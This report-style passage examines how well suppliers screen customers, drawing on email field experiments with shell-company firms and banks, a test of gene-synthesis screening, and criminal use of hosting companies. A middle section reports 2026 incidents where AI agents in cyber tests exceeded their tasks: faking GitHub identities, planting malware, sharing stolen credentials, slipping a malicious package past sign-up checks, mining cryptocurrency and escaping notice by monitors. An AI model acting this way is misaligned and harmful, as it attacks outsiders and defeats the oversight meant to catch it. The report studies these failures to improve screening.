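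The most likely explanation is supervision. Several countries that license these firms and audit their records had nearly perfect results. Poorer countries did better than rich ones, which suggests the checks are not especially expensive. Firms in tax havens may also find the paperwork easier because foreign clients are their main business.

Official country ratings barely predicted how firms behaved. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) compared the responses of 1,639 firms with the grades that the FATF gives countries. The grade for the rule on company ownership explained less than 4% of the variation in what firms did, and the grades for two related rules explained almost none. Firms in tax havens reacted markedly to reminders of international law, but firms elsewhere hardly reacted. Reminders may be more effective where firms already expect inspections.

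### The repeat experiment

Governments tightened their rules considerably after the first experiment, passing many new ownership laws in 2012 and 2013. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports a second round from 2020 and 2021, with about 5,400 emails asking for shell companies. Both columns show percentages of all emails.

| Outcome | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
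|---|---|---|
| No documents | 8.7 | 10.0 |
| Uncertified ID | 10.2 | 9.1 |
| Certified ID | 9.7 | 5.6 |
| Refused | 10.5 | 14.5 |
| No reply | 60.5 | 61.9 |

The shopping count fell from 11 to 10, so untraceable companies had, if anything, become slightly easier to get. The authors consider that change too small to put much weight on. The fall in requests for certified identification and the rise in refusals were both larger. But refusals stop good customers as well as bad ones, and refusal rates hardly varied between high-risk and low-risk customers.

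The two rounds are only roughly comparable. The second used a more thorough search for firms, so it may have included more that serve only domestic customers. Between the rounds, Mossack Fonseca, the law firm whose files were leaked as the Panama Papers, had also closed, and new firms had opened. The results are evidence against a large improvement but can't rule out a modest one.

One possible reason is that much of the reform produced public registers of beneficial owners that nobody verified. The British register, for example, listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. The study would also miss any benefit from these registers, because it counted only requests for documents.

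Rules still seem to matter somewhat. In the first round, countries with stricter financial rules on paper tended to have more compliant firms, and a score for strictness explained about 17% of the variation in compliance. The authors call this relationship relatively strong, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. Firms in the United States complied far less than the country's written rules would predict.

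### The experiment on banks

Banks are a harder test of the same idea because regulators watch them closely and fine them heavily. For *Behavioral Institutionalism*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021) used real companies this time, partly because lying to a bank in writing can be a crime. They registered companies in Australia and New Zealand as a low-risk baseline. Others came from places that the rules treat as riskier, including the British Virgin Islands, Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh. They also used a trust in Pakistan to suggest a risk of terrorist financing. Research assistants then contacted about 5,000 banks three times each to ask how to open an account, and also wrote to about 7,000 firms that arrange accounts for clients.

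Banks replied to 22.7% of 15,563 emails. As before, screening probably didn't cause most of the non-replies, since about 75% of banks had already ignored a harmless test message. The researchers also phoned 95 of the banks that hadn't replied and reached fewer than a quarter of them.

Among the banks that replied, the customer's risk made little difference. The Pakistani trust, and emails insisting that the owner would stay secret, led to more refusals, but the banks that were still interested didn't ask such customers for more proof than they asked of anyone else. They seem to have decided whether to accept a customer and then applied the same procedure to everyone they accepted, although international rules require closer scrutiny of riskier customers. The 116 scholars whom the researchers asked to predict the results expected much larger differences.

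The companies' size had no significant effect on the replies either, whether the emails mentioned $500,000 of recent business or $30 million. This is some evidence that willingness isn't the main explanation, because a bank that knowingly took risks for profit should have been keener on the larger customer. Findley and colleagues attribute the pattern to organisational scripts, meaning fixed routines that staff follow whoever is applying. In their summary of the published version, *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman 2024), they say only that the results may be consistent with this.

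A bank that follows a script can also check the wrong person. About a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not specify that they had to be the company owner's, so the research assistant who wrote the email could have sent their own passport. This is the central failure when the customer is a shell company, because the bank would have a genuine document and still not know who controlled the account. If many banks follow similar scripts, they may also miss the same customers.

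Both experiments relied on email correspondence, including follow-up questions, and not on completed applications. A bank might discover much more while processing a full application. Sharman went further in an earlier and much smaller study, *Shopping for Anonymous Shell Companies* (2010), by trying to form companies without proof of identity and then open bank accounts for them.

### The test of gene-synthesis firms

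Gene-synthesis firms make DNA to order, mostly for research laboratories. Many of them screen orders for sequences from dangerous organisms, and some check who the customer is. In *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) tested whether these checks would stop someone from acquiring fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, or of the toxin ricin.

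A team placed orders with 38 providers. The customer used a pseudonym, had no publications in molecular biology and gave the address of an organisation without a laboratory. The team disguised the orders, but screening that followed American guidance should still have detected them. The guidance then advised a provider to contact the customer's institution and confirm that the research was legitimate. According to Esvelt's testimony to the US Senate, *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences* (2024), the FBI had approved the test and everything the team ordered was legal to sell.

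Of the 38 providers, 36 shipped. Only one of those asked for evidence that a third party had authorised the work. It asked because it had detected ricin, and it then shipped the influenza fragments without comment. On these figures, a customer would need to approach barely more than one firm on average to receive a shipment, compared with 10 to 12 to obtain an untraceable company. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, because DNA firms were filling paid orders, while many company-formation firms never answered their email.

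A firm that shipped an order may have missed the sequence, or noticed it and sent it anyway. Several members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a trade group whose members screen voluntarily, told the team that they had detected the sequences but shipped them because the fragments were legal and individually harmless, and because they could not see what the customer had ordered elsewhere. Several added that they couldn't ask for authorisation without losing customers to less careful firms.

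This is the problem in Varian's model of shared effort, and competition makes it worse because a careful firm also loses the sale. Esvelt told the Senate that the trade group had itself asked Congress for regulation. These firms don't fit the usual categories well. They recognised a warning sign, so they were not simply deceived, but they had no evidence that this customer meant harm.

A second round tested whether a warning would help. The team's law enforcement contacts had indicated when they would have spoken to each provider. Several weeks after that, Edison and colleagues ordered undisguised influenza fragments from eight American firms outside the consortium. All eight shipped, and none verified the customer's identity, asked for authorisation or reported the order. The result resembles that of the shell-company study, where reminders failed, but the team had only its contacts' word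 that the conversations would take place.

A legal duty appears to have worked better. France regulates some fragments, and after this became widely known in 2024, more providers serving French researchers adopted screening tools. According to Edison and colleagues, these providers had earlier turned down free ones. They give no figures for the change, so its size is unclear. Screening software can also improve quickly once developers know about a weakness. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* reports that updated tools caught about 97% of the problematic sequences in a later study led by Microsoft. Such updates help firms that would otherwise miss a sequence, but they don't stop a firm from shipping one it has noticed.

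### Cloud and payment firms

Egan and Heim (2023) propose in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the US government require cloud companies to identify their customers as banks do. The experiments suggest that copying the banks' rules would not be enough. Banks are already required to check risky customers more closely, but in the email experiments they mostly didn't. Results were better where someone inspected the firms, so a cloud scheme would probably need inspections or test purchases from the start.

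The measured rates apply less well to cloud companies. Customers usually sign up for a cloud service through a website, so their applications don't go unanswered as an email to a small law firm might. The 22% acceptance rate among replies is therefore a more natural starting guess than the 8.7% rate among all emails. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates cloud companies, counts more than 100 businesses renting out GPUs, the chips used for AI. An unidentified customer who tried 100 of them would get about nine acceptances at the 8.7% rate and 22 at the 22% rate. But nobody measured either rate on a cloud company, and a business that rents out expensive chips may check more carefully than one that registers companies for a few hundred dollars.

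Cloud companies also have an advantage that the sellers in these experiments lacked. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* notes that a cloud provider can keep verifying its customers and restrict their access if they fail, while a chip seller loses control after the first sale. The test customers never used a company, an account or a server for any length of time, so the experiments measure only the initial check, not how long a customer could operate before being detected (dwell time).

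The bank experiment is the closest evidence for payment firms, especially its finding about whose passport the bank asks to see. Many payment firms verify identity automatically, through an app or a website, so there is no employee who might overlook a strange request or notice one. An automated check follows a fixed script, so the same insensitivity to risk seems likely unless its designers make it treat customers differently.

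Audits of cloud companies' customer checks are hard to find. SemiAnalysis' *Most Neoclouds Suck at Security* uses a similar method, because its testers examine AI-focused cloud companies from a customer's position. But they look for outdated software and known vulnerabilities, so the results don't show whether a company knows who its customers are.

Such an audit looks feasible. Findley and colleagues covered most of the world with a team of research assistants, and they estimated that each reply took a firm three to five minutes. A design that the biotechnology group EBRC has announced for DNA firms may be more useful. *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a plan to vary both the customer's attributes and the riskiness of the order, and to record how firms follow up. Researchers could adapt this to cloud hosts by varying the customer's papers and the amount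 of computing requested, then keeping the accounts open to see how long each host took to ask a question. They would also need to decide who gets the firms' names. Findley and colleagues destroyed their record of the names to protect the firms, so no regulator could use the results to find the ones that had failed.

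## What suppliers noticed when AI agents used their services in 2025 and 2026

People wrote the emails from the invented customers in the field experiments. In 2026 several AI agents opened accounts, used other people's accounts and ran code on other people's machines without permission, so there is now some evidence of how suppliers react when the customer is an AI.

None of these agents was a rogue AI in the full sense. Most were doing cybersecurity exercises that their operators had set, and the operators paid for the computing. The agents never had to rent a server to keep running, so the incidents are better evidence about free accounts and stolen access than about hosting or payment.

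### False accounts on GitHub

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking ability by asking them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In July 2026 it ran one such test 122 times to compare seven models. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs were affected.

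Much of this happened on GitHub, a site where developers publish code and propose changes to each other's projects. In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent wrongly concluded that it could reach its target through a real developer's open-source project. It opened a GitHub account and proposed a change that contained hidden malware. It then opened a second account under another name to vouch for the first. Both accounts were free, so GitHub had no payment record and little evidence beyond the accounts' activity.

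SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that GitHub suspended an account after an agent had used it to create several malicious code repositories. The agent appealed the suspension. But the agents had other accounts and shared them. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* describes agents in separate test runs finding each other through GitHub, passing on login details and leaving instructions for one another. An agent that received a login this way never went through the sign-up check.

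AISI credits the project's human maintainer with refusing the malicious code. SC Media gives more of the credit to Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas who spotted the malware and warned the maintainer. The agent's two accounts argued with Demir in public, and he began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious, and the maintainer closed the request. Demir didn't know he was arguing with an AI, but he could tell that the code was dangerous without knowing who was behind it.

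The unsanctioned activity began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's own network monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of its systems, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The agent's response to restrictions on GitHub had produced the traffic that set off the alert. The restrictions failed to keep the agent out, but they made it easier to notice. However, the alert went to AISI, which operated the agent and knew what its machines should have been sending, whereas a rogue AI might have no operator watching it.

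The three days are also a poor measure of dwell time on GitHub, because AISI stopped the agents while some of their accounts were presumably still open. Nobody knows how long those accounts would otherwise have lasted.

### Why agents gave up in the October follow-up

AISI returned to the incident in October, when *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated exercises in which they could attack outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, in 32%. None of the other six did so in more than 8%.

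When Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and several other models stopped short of an attack, they mostly reasoned that it would be harmful or outside the task. Mythos 5 and two older models mostly cited practical barriers. In one example, Mythos 5 abandoned its plan because it could not get a working email account or a GitHub account. A supplier's refusal at sign-up can therefore stop an agent that has no objection to the attack itself.

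These exercises can't show how often real sign-up checks would do this, because the websites were simulated and another AI model decided whether each obstacle held. The results are evidence about how the agents respond to a barrier, not about how good GitHub's barriers are. Järviniemi and colleagues also suggest that the models that stopped for practical reasons could attack more often where attacking is easier.

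Later Anthropic models behaved much better in the same exercises. Mythos 5.1 attempted delivery in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. But these models also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment, and Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from that suspicion. The result for GPT-6 Astra is uncertain for another reason. In 89% of runs it stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. A supplier would be unwise to count on newer models to show restraint.

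### One lenient email provider

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the clearest real example of one lenient supplier undoing the work of stricter ones. In one test, a Mythos 5 agent was asked to break into a fictional company. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The agent decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry most people use to install Python software.

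To publish its package, the agent needed a PyPI account, which required an email address. To get an email address, it needed a phone number. It couldn't find a free phone service, so it tried to get money for a number. It tried payment credentials and searched for cryptocurrency, but neither worked. It then found a free email provider with fewer sign-up requirements. PyPI blocks addresses from some email providers, but it had not blocked this one, according to Anthropic's fuller assessment in September. The agent registered and published the package.

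Most of the checks in this chain worked. The stricter email providers required a phone number, which the agent had no money to buy. But one provider didn't ask for one, so the agent got an email account anyway, as the model of independent suppliers predicts for a market with so many suppliers.

PyPI relied on email providers to do part of its checking, so its own check was only as strong as the laxest provider whose addresses it accepted. PyPI could strengthen this check on its own by accepting addresses from fewer providers, but it would then turn away some honest developers.

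The stricter suppliers did make the agent work hard. It settled on its plan by about the 70th of its 1,881 actions and published its first package at around the 1,400th. Anthropic reports that the agent spent most of the session trying to upload the package, though it doesn't attribute every action in between to sign-up checks. Anthropic was paying for the computing, so the delay cost the agent nothing. An agent that had to earn the money for its own computing would have paid for about 1,300 actions before it got anything in return, and might have run out of money first.

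PyPI's automated security systems removed the package within about an hour, whereas phishing sites have often survived for days. By then, 15 outside systems had installed it. Anthropic now believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One company's scanner leaked its login credentials, and the agent used them to enter that company's live database. The agent continued after the removal and was preparing another malicious package when its session timed out.

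PyPI had recognised a bad package without needing to know who had uploaded it. The breach of the security company took longer to discover. Anthropic found it in late July, during a review it started because OpenAI had just disclosed an incident of its own. The review covered 141,006 test runs and found two further incidents, in which agents broke into companies through weak passwords and similar gaps. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything, although the earliest incident dated from April. The first search missed a fourth case, from January, which came to light only in August.

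### Whether a supplier could have warned the agent off

The agent in the PyPI case kept telling itself that it was inside a simulation, so a clear notice from a supplier might have stopped it. The agent took PyPI's bot protection as a sign that it was on the real internet, but dismissed the idea one step later.

Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. Hints that the internet was real made the agent more likely to acknowledge the possibility, but had no significant effect on what it did. When a line explicitly stated that the server was live on the public internet, the agent never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do it. A reminder of which systems were within the task stopped the agent 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier.

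A supplier could plausibly show a similar notice at sign-up and repeat it before any important step. This would cost very little, but it could only help with an agent that doesn't realize it is dealing with a real company, and a rogue AI might already know that.

There is also weak evidence that identity checks could deter such an agent before it tries to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers paused the run and questioned the agent about registering an account, it answered that it would abort if it met identity verification that looked genuine.

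In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 often kept attacking in situations where, when asked separately, it answered that the attack would harm a real person. Its promises about a future check are therefore weak evidence of what it would do.

### Other customers' credentials and machines

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model did most of the hacking, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents first gained access with login credentials that real users had left exposed on the internet. On July 10, one agent found 14 of these in a public dataset on Hugging Face and passed them to other agents.

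A request with valid credentials looks as if it comes from the user who owns them, so the agents would still have got in if Hugging Face had checked those users' passports. The users who exposed their credentials were at fault, and perhaps Hugging Face was too, for continuing to accept them. The credentials were in a public dataset on its own platform, so it could in principle have searched for them and cancelled them. It is open to debate whether a reasonable firm would have done so. If it would, Hugging Face was negligent rather than unwitting.

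OpenAI also found an earlier episode, which it has not linked to the July breach. On May 26, agents in an unrelated test used exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository and host a small web application. Of all the agents in these incidents, they came closest to getting hosting directly from a supplier, and they did so for free and in someone else's name.

Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected the intrusion itself, largely with its own AI, and recognised that an autonomous agent system was behind it. The company published these findings on July 16, five days after the agents first ran their own commands on its servers. OpenAI took longer, although it had more information. A monitoring tool had flagged unusual activity in its research environment on June 27, but the staff on call advised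 that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI took the affected system offline because of an outage in early July, but resumed testing on July 7. It did not link its agents to the Hugging Face breach until July 20.

As with phishing sites, each of the two companies held part of the evidence, and they made that connection by sharing it. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files stored in an account at another company, which it calls Organization 1, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and had come across the same account in its investigation. The agents had been using the account, again with an exposed credential, to store stolen data and attack tools. Their activity would have looked to Organization 1 like an existing customer storing files. OpenAI traced the account 11 days after the agents are first known to have had the credential for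 it.

A customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power, had put an application online that anyone could use without logging in. An agent took over the application's container, a sealed-off portion of a server, and used it to run code and relay requests to other services. Modal confirmed that its platform had not been compromised. The customer was presumably genuine, and any check on it would have found nothing wrong. By negligently leaving the application open, the customer had supplied the agent with computing power without meaning to.

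A host can know exactly who rents each machine and still provide computing to an unknown AI through a customer's mistake, though calling the host a supplier in that case stretches the definition. Better identity checks wouldn't help, but the host could require a login on public applications by default or warn customers when their traffic changes suddenly.

### Agents on their operators' own accounts

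While researchers at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, were training an agent called ROME, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from their training servers. They first suspected an ordinary security breach. When they compared the alerts with records of the agent's activity, they found that it had diverted some of the computing to mining cryptocurrency. Alibaba Cloud's customer was a team at its own parent company, so there was no false identity to find, and only monitoring what the machines were doing could have raised the alarm.

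Another agent ran up a bill of $6,531 with Amazon. A bill like that is a clear warning to the account holder but a much weaker one to a cloud company, because many customers suddenly use more computing for good reasons. A spending limit would protect the account holder without the cloud company having to work out who, or what, was in control.

In October 2026 a malware agent searched for exposed model servers, which are computers that run AI models and that outsiders can reach. An agent that found one could run on its AI model at the owner's expense. No customer check would apply, as with the hijacked household devices that Zhou and Freeman warn about.

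### What customer screening could have caught

The main cases differ in how the agents got access and in who found out.

| Service | How the agent got access | Who found out | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Free accounts under false names | GitHub, a student and AISI | Up to three days before AISI's alert |
| PyPI | Free account with an address from a lenient email provider | PyPI's automated systems | About an hour after publication |
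| Hugging Face | Users' exposed credentials, then security flaws | Hugging Face | Five days at most |
| Organization 1 | A user's exposed credential | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Up to 11 days |
| Modal | Another customer's open application | OpenAI | At least a week |

GitHub and PyPI were the only services where an agent applied as a new customer. Requiring identity documents might well have prevented this, since the agent in the PyPI case couldn't even get a phone number. But these are free platforms that depend on volunteers, and a document check would burden every honest developer in order to stop a handful of agents. A lighter rule, such as holding back a new account's first package until a scanner has examined it, would probably do more good with less burden.

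In the other three cases, the account or machine belonged to a genuine customer, so screening that customer again would have achieved nothing. Two ordinary security measures would have helped: cancelling leaked credentials quickly and not leaving applications open.

No agent in these cases set up a company or paid for a service in a false name, so the cases provide no direct test of the shell customers in the field experiments. The simpler explanation is that free, stolen and open access was easier to get and the operators were already paying for the computing, although shell customers may also turn out to matter little. If suppliers closed the easy routes, agents might turn to paid accounts and false papers. The one agent that tried to pay for something didn't have the money, so its case doesn't show whether the seller would have checked its identity.

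None of the suppliers appears to have been willing to serve a rogue AI, either, so sanctions on willing suppliers would have made no difference to any of these incidents. Stricter customer checks would have affected only some of them. Based on this small sample, the largest gains would come from reducing a kind of negligence that neither policy addresses directly.

The suppliers that raised an alarm had noticed damage. PyPI found malware, Hugging Face found an intruder, and Alibaba Cloud's firewall detected suspicious traffic. A rogue AI that rented a server, did bookkeeping for clients and paid on time would produce none of these signals, so detecting such an agent would probably take longer than the times in the table.

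### Incidents that nobody has found

These cases are few, and they aren't independent. Most of AISI's 19 actions were part of a single line of activity by one agent. Järviniemi and colleagues also list incidents involving models from Google and Meta, so the problem isn't confined to two developers. But the total is still far too small to estimate a miss rate, and no one knows how many suppliers turned the agents away.

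The tests were also unusually permissive because AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI had all switched off safeguards that normally accompany the models. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. This is reassuring about these companies' ordinary customers, but less so about a rogue AI, which might be running from a copied model without any filters.

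The task also affects how an agent gets access to services. An agent told to break into a network will look for passwords and unlocked machines. One told to run a small business might sign up for services and pay for them, and its suppliers would face different checks. Stolen access is therefore probably more common in these incidents than among AI agents in general.

Developers found most of the well-hidden cases by reviewing past activity. After its first review, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents of similar severity. The Record reports that AISI began scanning about 40,000 older test runs. Developers can miss incidents even when they have the transcripts. Anthropic found that its newer monitors, which read an agent's written reasoning, would have missed the PyPI incident because that reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated.

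If a rogue AI ran on a copied model, the model's developer would have no transcripts of its activity, so investigators would have to rely on suppliers' logs. Suppliers might already have deleted those logs, since even Anthropic's January incident took about seven months to come to light.

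## Measurements of criminal use of ordinary hosting companies

The AI agents in the 2026 incidents mostly used free accounts or other people's access. Criminals have been renting servers for about twenty years and want to keep them, so their experience is a better guide to what would happen if a rogue AI tried to rent one. They can use a "bulletproof" host, which knowingly serves criminals, or an ordinary host that doesn't know what they are doing or doesn't look. The more criminal hosting there is at ordinary companies, the stronger the case for better screening.

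Bulletproof hosts originally ran their own networks, which other companies could recognise and block as a whole. Many then began renting space from ordinary hosting companies and reselling it, as Alrwais, Liao and colleagues describe in *Under the Shadow of Sunshine* (2017). According to Intel 471's *A new era of bulletproof hosting providers emerge*, criminals now typically rent disposable virtual servers (each a share of a physical machine) inside legitimate networks.

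### Bulletproof resellers inside ordinary networks

Alrwais and colleagues took about 30,000 internet addresses from a commercial blocklist over three days in July 2016 and looked up who ran each one. Only 50, or 0.17%, were in networks with a bad enough reputation to count as bulletproof, and the rest were in ordinary networks.

The 0.17% figure understates the role of willing suppliers, because a bulletproof reseller inside an ordinary network counts as ordinary. About 80% of the addresses were in blocks that a network had set aside for a particular use or customer, and customers managed 43% of those blocks. Resellers or other customers may therefore have managed roughly a third of the addresses, and nobody knows how many of them were willing. The blocklist may also have included hacked machines, whose owners were not supplying anyone.

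Willing hosts still do a lot of business. In October 2026 officials seized the domain of Virtualine, a Russian-language bulletproof host. It had received almost a fifth of the illicit payments that researchers tracked in 2026, according to *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine* (Kapko, 2026). Payments to a willing host don't show whose machines it was using, so this figure isn't comparable with the 0.17%.

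Alrwais and colleagues tested how carefully ordinary hosts check their resellers by applying to two hosts as an invented person with a new web address and a working phone number. Both accepted within days. One confirmed the phone number by text message, and the other made a phone call that was mostly a sales pitch. The servers cost $79 and $215 a month. Two applications are too few to show how often such checks fail, but both hosts would have learned more by asking for an identity document.

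The researchers also bought servers from bulletproof hosts. A Russian one checked them more thoroughly, asking how they had heard of it and why they didn't speak Russian. It then refunded their payment within minutes because it suspected they were security researchers. Even a host that knowingly serves criminals might therefore refuse a rogue AI if it suspected a trap.

### How well outsiders can detect them

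Alrwais and colleagues then built a classifier to find blocks of addresses under criminal control. They trained it on 891 blocks that the anti-spam group Spamhaus had linked to known offenders and 818 belonging to large hosting companies. Its 14 measures came from address registrations, records of which websites had used each address, and the network's reputation. For example, websites on criminal blocks tend to come and go quickly.

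On labelled blocks held back from training, the classifier caught 98% of the malicious ones, and only 1.5% of the blocks it flagged were clean. It did much worse on harder data, catching 55% of blocks that known spam operations had used in the past and a third of the 21 blocks containing servers the researchers had bought. It also flagged 43% of one small set of clean blocks, all at a single cloud company. These tests are imperfect because a block with one criminal server in it can otherwise be legitimate. For example, one of the purchased servers was in a block belonging to Amazon.

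Between December 2015 and August 2016, each full scan covered about 192,000 blocks. The classifier flagged about 20,000 blocks per scan and 39,000 overall, in 3,200 networks. Most blocks are clean, so even a low false positive rate produces many mistakes. At the 1.6% rate from the first test, about 2,800 of the 20,000 would be clean. At the 4.5% rate measured on blocks hosting popular websites, some of which may have hosted something abusive, about 8,000 would be. The researchers checked 20 flagged blocks by hand, replacing any they couldn't judge, and found one false positive. The scan is good evidence that the problem was widespread, but the count of 39,000 is approximate.

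The classifier was also slow. Excluding the blocks it flagged in the first scan, it took an average of 130 days to detect a block, while the blocks that hosts withdrew from use had lasted an average of 120 days. Websites that moved between flagged blocks survived for an average of 6.7 months. The time a customer spends at one host can therefore understate how long it stays online, and the same would be true of a rogue AI that could move before each closure.

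### Large hosts and careless hosts

A large host will have more criminal customers than a small one even if it checks just as carefully. In the scan by Alrwais and colleagues, AT&T had the fifth-highest number of flagged blocks, 785, but these were only 0.06% of all its blocks. Peg Tech, a data-centre company, had the most, 2,835, which were 51% of all its blocks. The researchers found many online reports of Peg Tech ignoring complaints.

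Size can't explain a difference that large, and carelessness may explain only part of it. A cheap host that sells to resellers will attract more criminals than a phone company, even if their checks are identical. The classifier may also be more accurate on some networks than others. It flagged 71% of the blocks at a Thai internet provider, which could mean that customers had been hacked or that the method was faulty. Measuring the effect of a host's practices would require comparing hosts that have similar sizes, prices and types of customer but check their customers differently.

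Fifty networks held more than half of the flagged blocks. Reforming them would affect a large share of the problem at first, but the criminals could move to the remaining 3,150 networks.

### The records of MaxiDed

Outsiders can rarely tell what a host knew about its customers. Dutch and Thai police obtained better evidence in May 2018, when they shut down MaxiDed, a bulletproof host registered in Dominica, and seized its servers. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) analysed MaxiDed's orders, payments and server records back to 2011. The police had also run a wiretap for more than two years, and the intercepted data were consistent with the seized records.

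MaxiDed had no network of its own. Fourteen outside merchants used its website to offer servers from 394 ordinary hosting companies. The site listed the kinds of abuse allowed on each server, and MaxiDed took 20% of each sale. Most of the merchants seem to have been retail customers with no reseller agreement, so the hosts had little reason to ask who else would use the machines.

Alrwais and colleagues' classifier would have missed most of these servers, because it relies on public records of which customer holds each block of IP addresses. Noroozian and colleagues checked a sample of servers at 22 reputable hosts and found no such record for 76% of them.

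MaxiDed was a willing host, but its merchants had to get their servers from ordinary companies, so better screening at those companies could have reduced its supply. Closing MaxiDed left the merchants free to sell servers from the same hosts through another website. This possible advantage of screening over sanctions is absent from the simple model, in which willing suppliers had their own servers and better screening at ordinary suppliers did not reduce their supply.

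Noroozian and colleagues looked for a choke point and found few good ones. Fifteen hosts supplied half of the abuse-tolerant servers that MaxiDed sold, but the merchants had hundreds of alternatives. Customers bought only about a fifth of the 14,931 abuse-tolerant offers, so demand limited the market more than supply did. Two merchants made about 70% of these sales, and stopping them would have hurt the business badly, but outsiders had no practical way to identify them. Payments were a weak point in the early years, until MaxiDed began accepting cryptocurrencies.

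MaxiDed's most promising weakness was probably its thin profit margin. A typical dedicated server cost $95 a month, or $146 if abuse was allowed, and a typical virtual server cost $25, or $35 with abuse allowed. MaxiDed took in $3.4 million over seven years and kept about $280,000 before paying for staff and offices. It lost money in both 2017 and 2018. Noroozian and colleagues conclude that even a slight rise in costs might have made it unsustainable. Stricter checks at ordinary hosts could raise costs that much even if the merchants eventually passed them.

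But MaxiDed was less fragile than its accounts suggest. Its owners also ran a file-sharing site, which used about $400,000 worth of MaxiDed's servers without paying and made about $4.4 million in profit. They might have kept MaxiDed running at a loss to support that site.

### How often ordinary hosts cut criminals off

The same records show how often hosts closed a server before the customer's lease ran out. The rows group servers by the riskiest activity MaxiDed openly allowed on them.

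| Riskiest activity allowed | Median monthly price | Median lease | Cut off early |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | 91 days | 16% |
| File sharing, pirated or adult content | $67 | 92 days | 18% |
| Private relays, servers for file sharing | $55 | 90 days | 23% |
| Link spam, gambling, counterfeit pharmacies | $108 | 61 days | 20% |
| Scanning other people's machines | $164 | 46 days | 15% |
| Sending traffic with forged addresses | $174 | 31 days | 19% |

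About four in five of the abuse-tolerant servers stayed up for as long as the customer had paid for, so in most cases the host's monitoring made no difference. Hosts may not have minded some of the milder activities, such as adult content, but they cut off a similar share of the servers used for the riskiest activities.

Customers with riskier plans took shorter leases because they expected to lose the server. Per day of lease, hosts closed the riskiest servers at about three times the rate of servers used for file sharing and adult content. Even at the higher rate, a server would have lasted nearly five months on average if its customer had kept renting it. This estimate is crude because it relies on median leases and assumes a constant risk of closure, but it is still far longer than the 30-day dwell time in the model's example.

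Hosts may have been slow partly because complaints went to the wrong company. Alrwais and colleagues found that many cheaper hosts leave complaints to their resellers, which doesn't help if the reseller is complicit. MaxiDed passed complaints on to the customers they were about, and in one exchange it charged a customer a $300 "abuse fee" to turn a suspended server back on. Blocklists didn't help much either. In 2017, the most thorough blocklist that Noroozian and colleagues checked included only 40 of the 906 addresses that MaxiDed's customers were using.

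Other hosts receive complaints but delay acting on them. Recorded Future's *Malicious Infrastructure Finds Stability with aurologic GmbH*, a report on a German hosting company, criticises upstream providers that leave their customers to handle abuse and act only when the law compels them. A host that has received complaints and still waits already has the information that better screening would provide, so it is negligent at best.

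MaxiDed's records can't show whether more complaints would have led to faster removal, because the worst servers presumably attracted the most complaints. Researchers could test this fairly by reporting a random half of a list of abusive servers to their hosts and comparing how long the two halves stayed online, but they would have to leave the other half unreported during the test.

### Funnull's use of Amazon and Microsoft

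Funnull was a content delivery network, a service that relays websites through servers in many places so that they load quickly. Most of its customers seem to have been criminals. *Infrastructure Laundering*, a January 2025 report by the security company Silent Push, counted more than 200,000 website names on the network over a few weeks in autumn 2024, about 95% of them generated by software. The sites included fake trading platforms, imitations of well-known casinos, and imitations of luxury shops designed to steal customers' passwords.

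The company had a different name and different owners before 2022. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) found a message from the former owner of Anjie, a network based in the Philippines, saying that "villains" had persuaded the owner's family to sell it. A supplier that had checked Anjie only before the sale would not have known about the new owners. Customer checks therefore need to include watching for changes in ownership.

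Silent Push found that Funnull had rented more than 1,200 internet addresses from Amazon and nearly 200 from Microsoft. Most lasted no more than a few weeks, and some only days. But Funnull got new ones every few weeks, and in December 2024 the two companies still supplied nearly 40% of its addresses.

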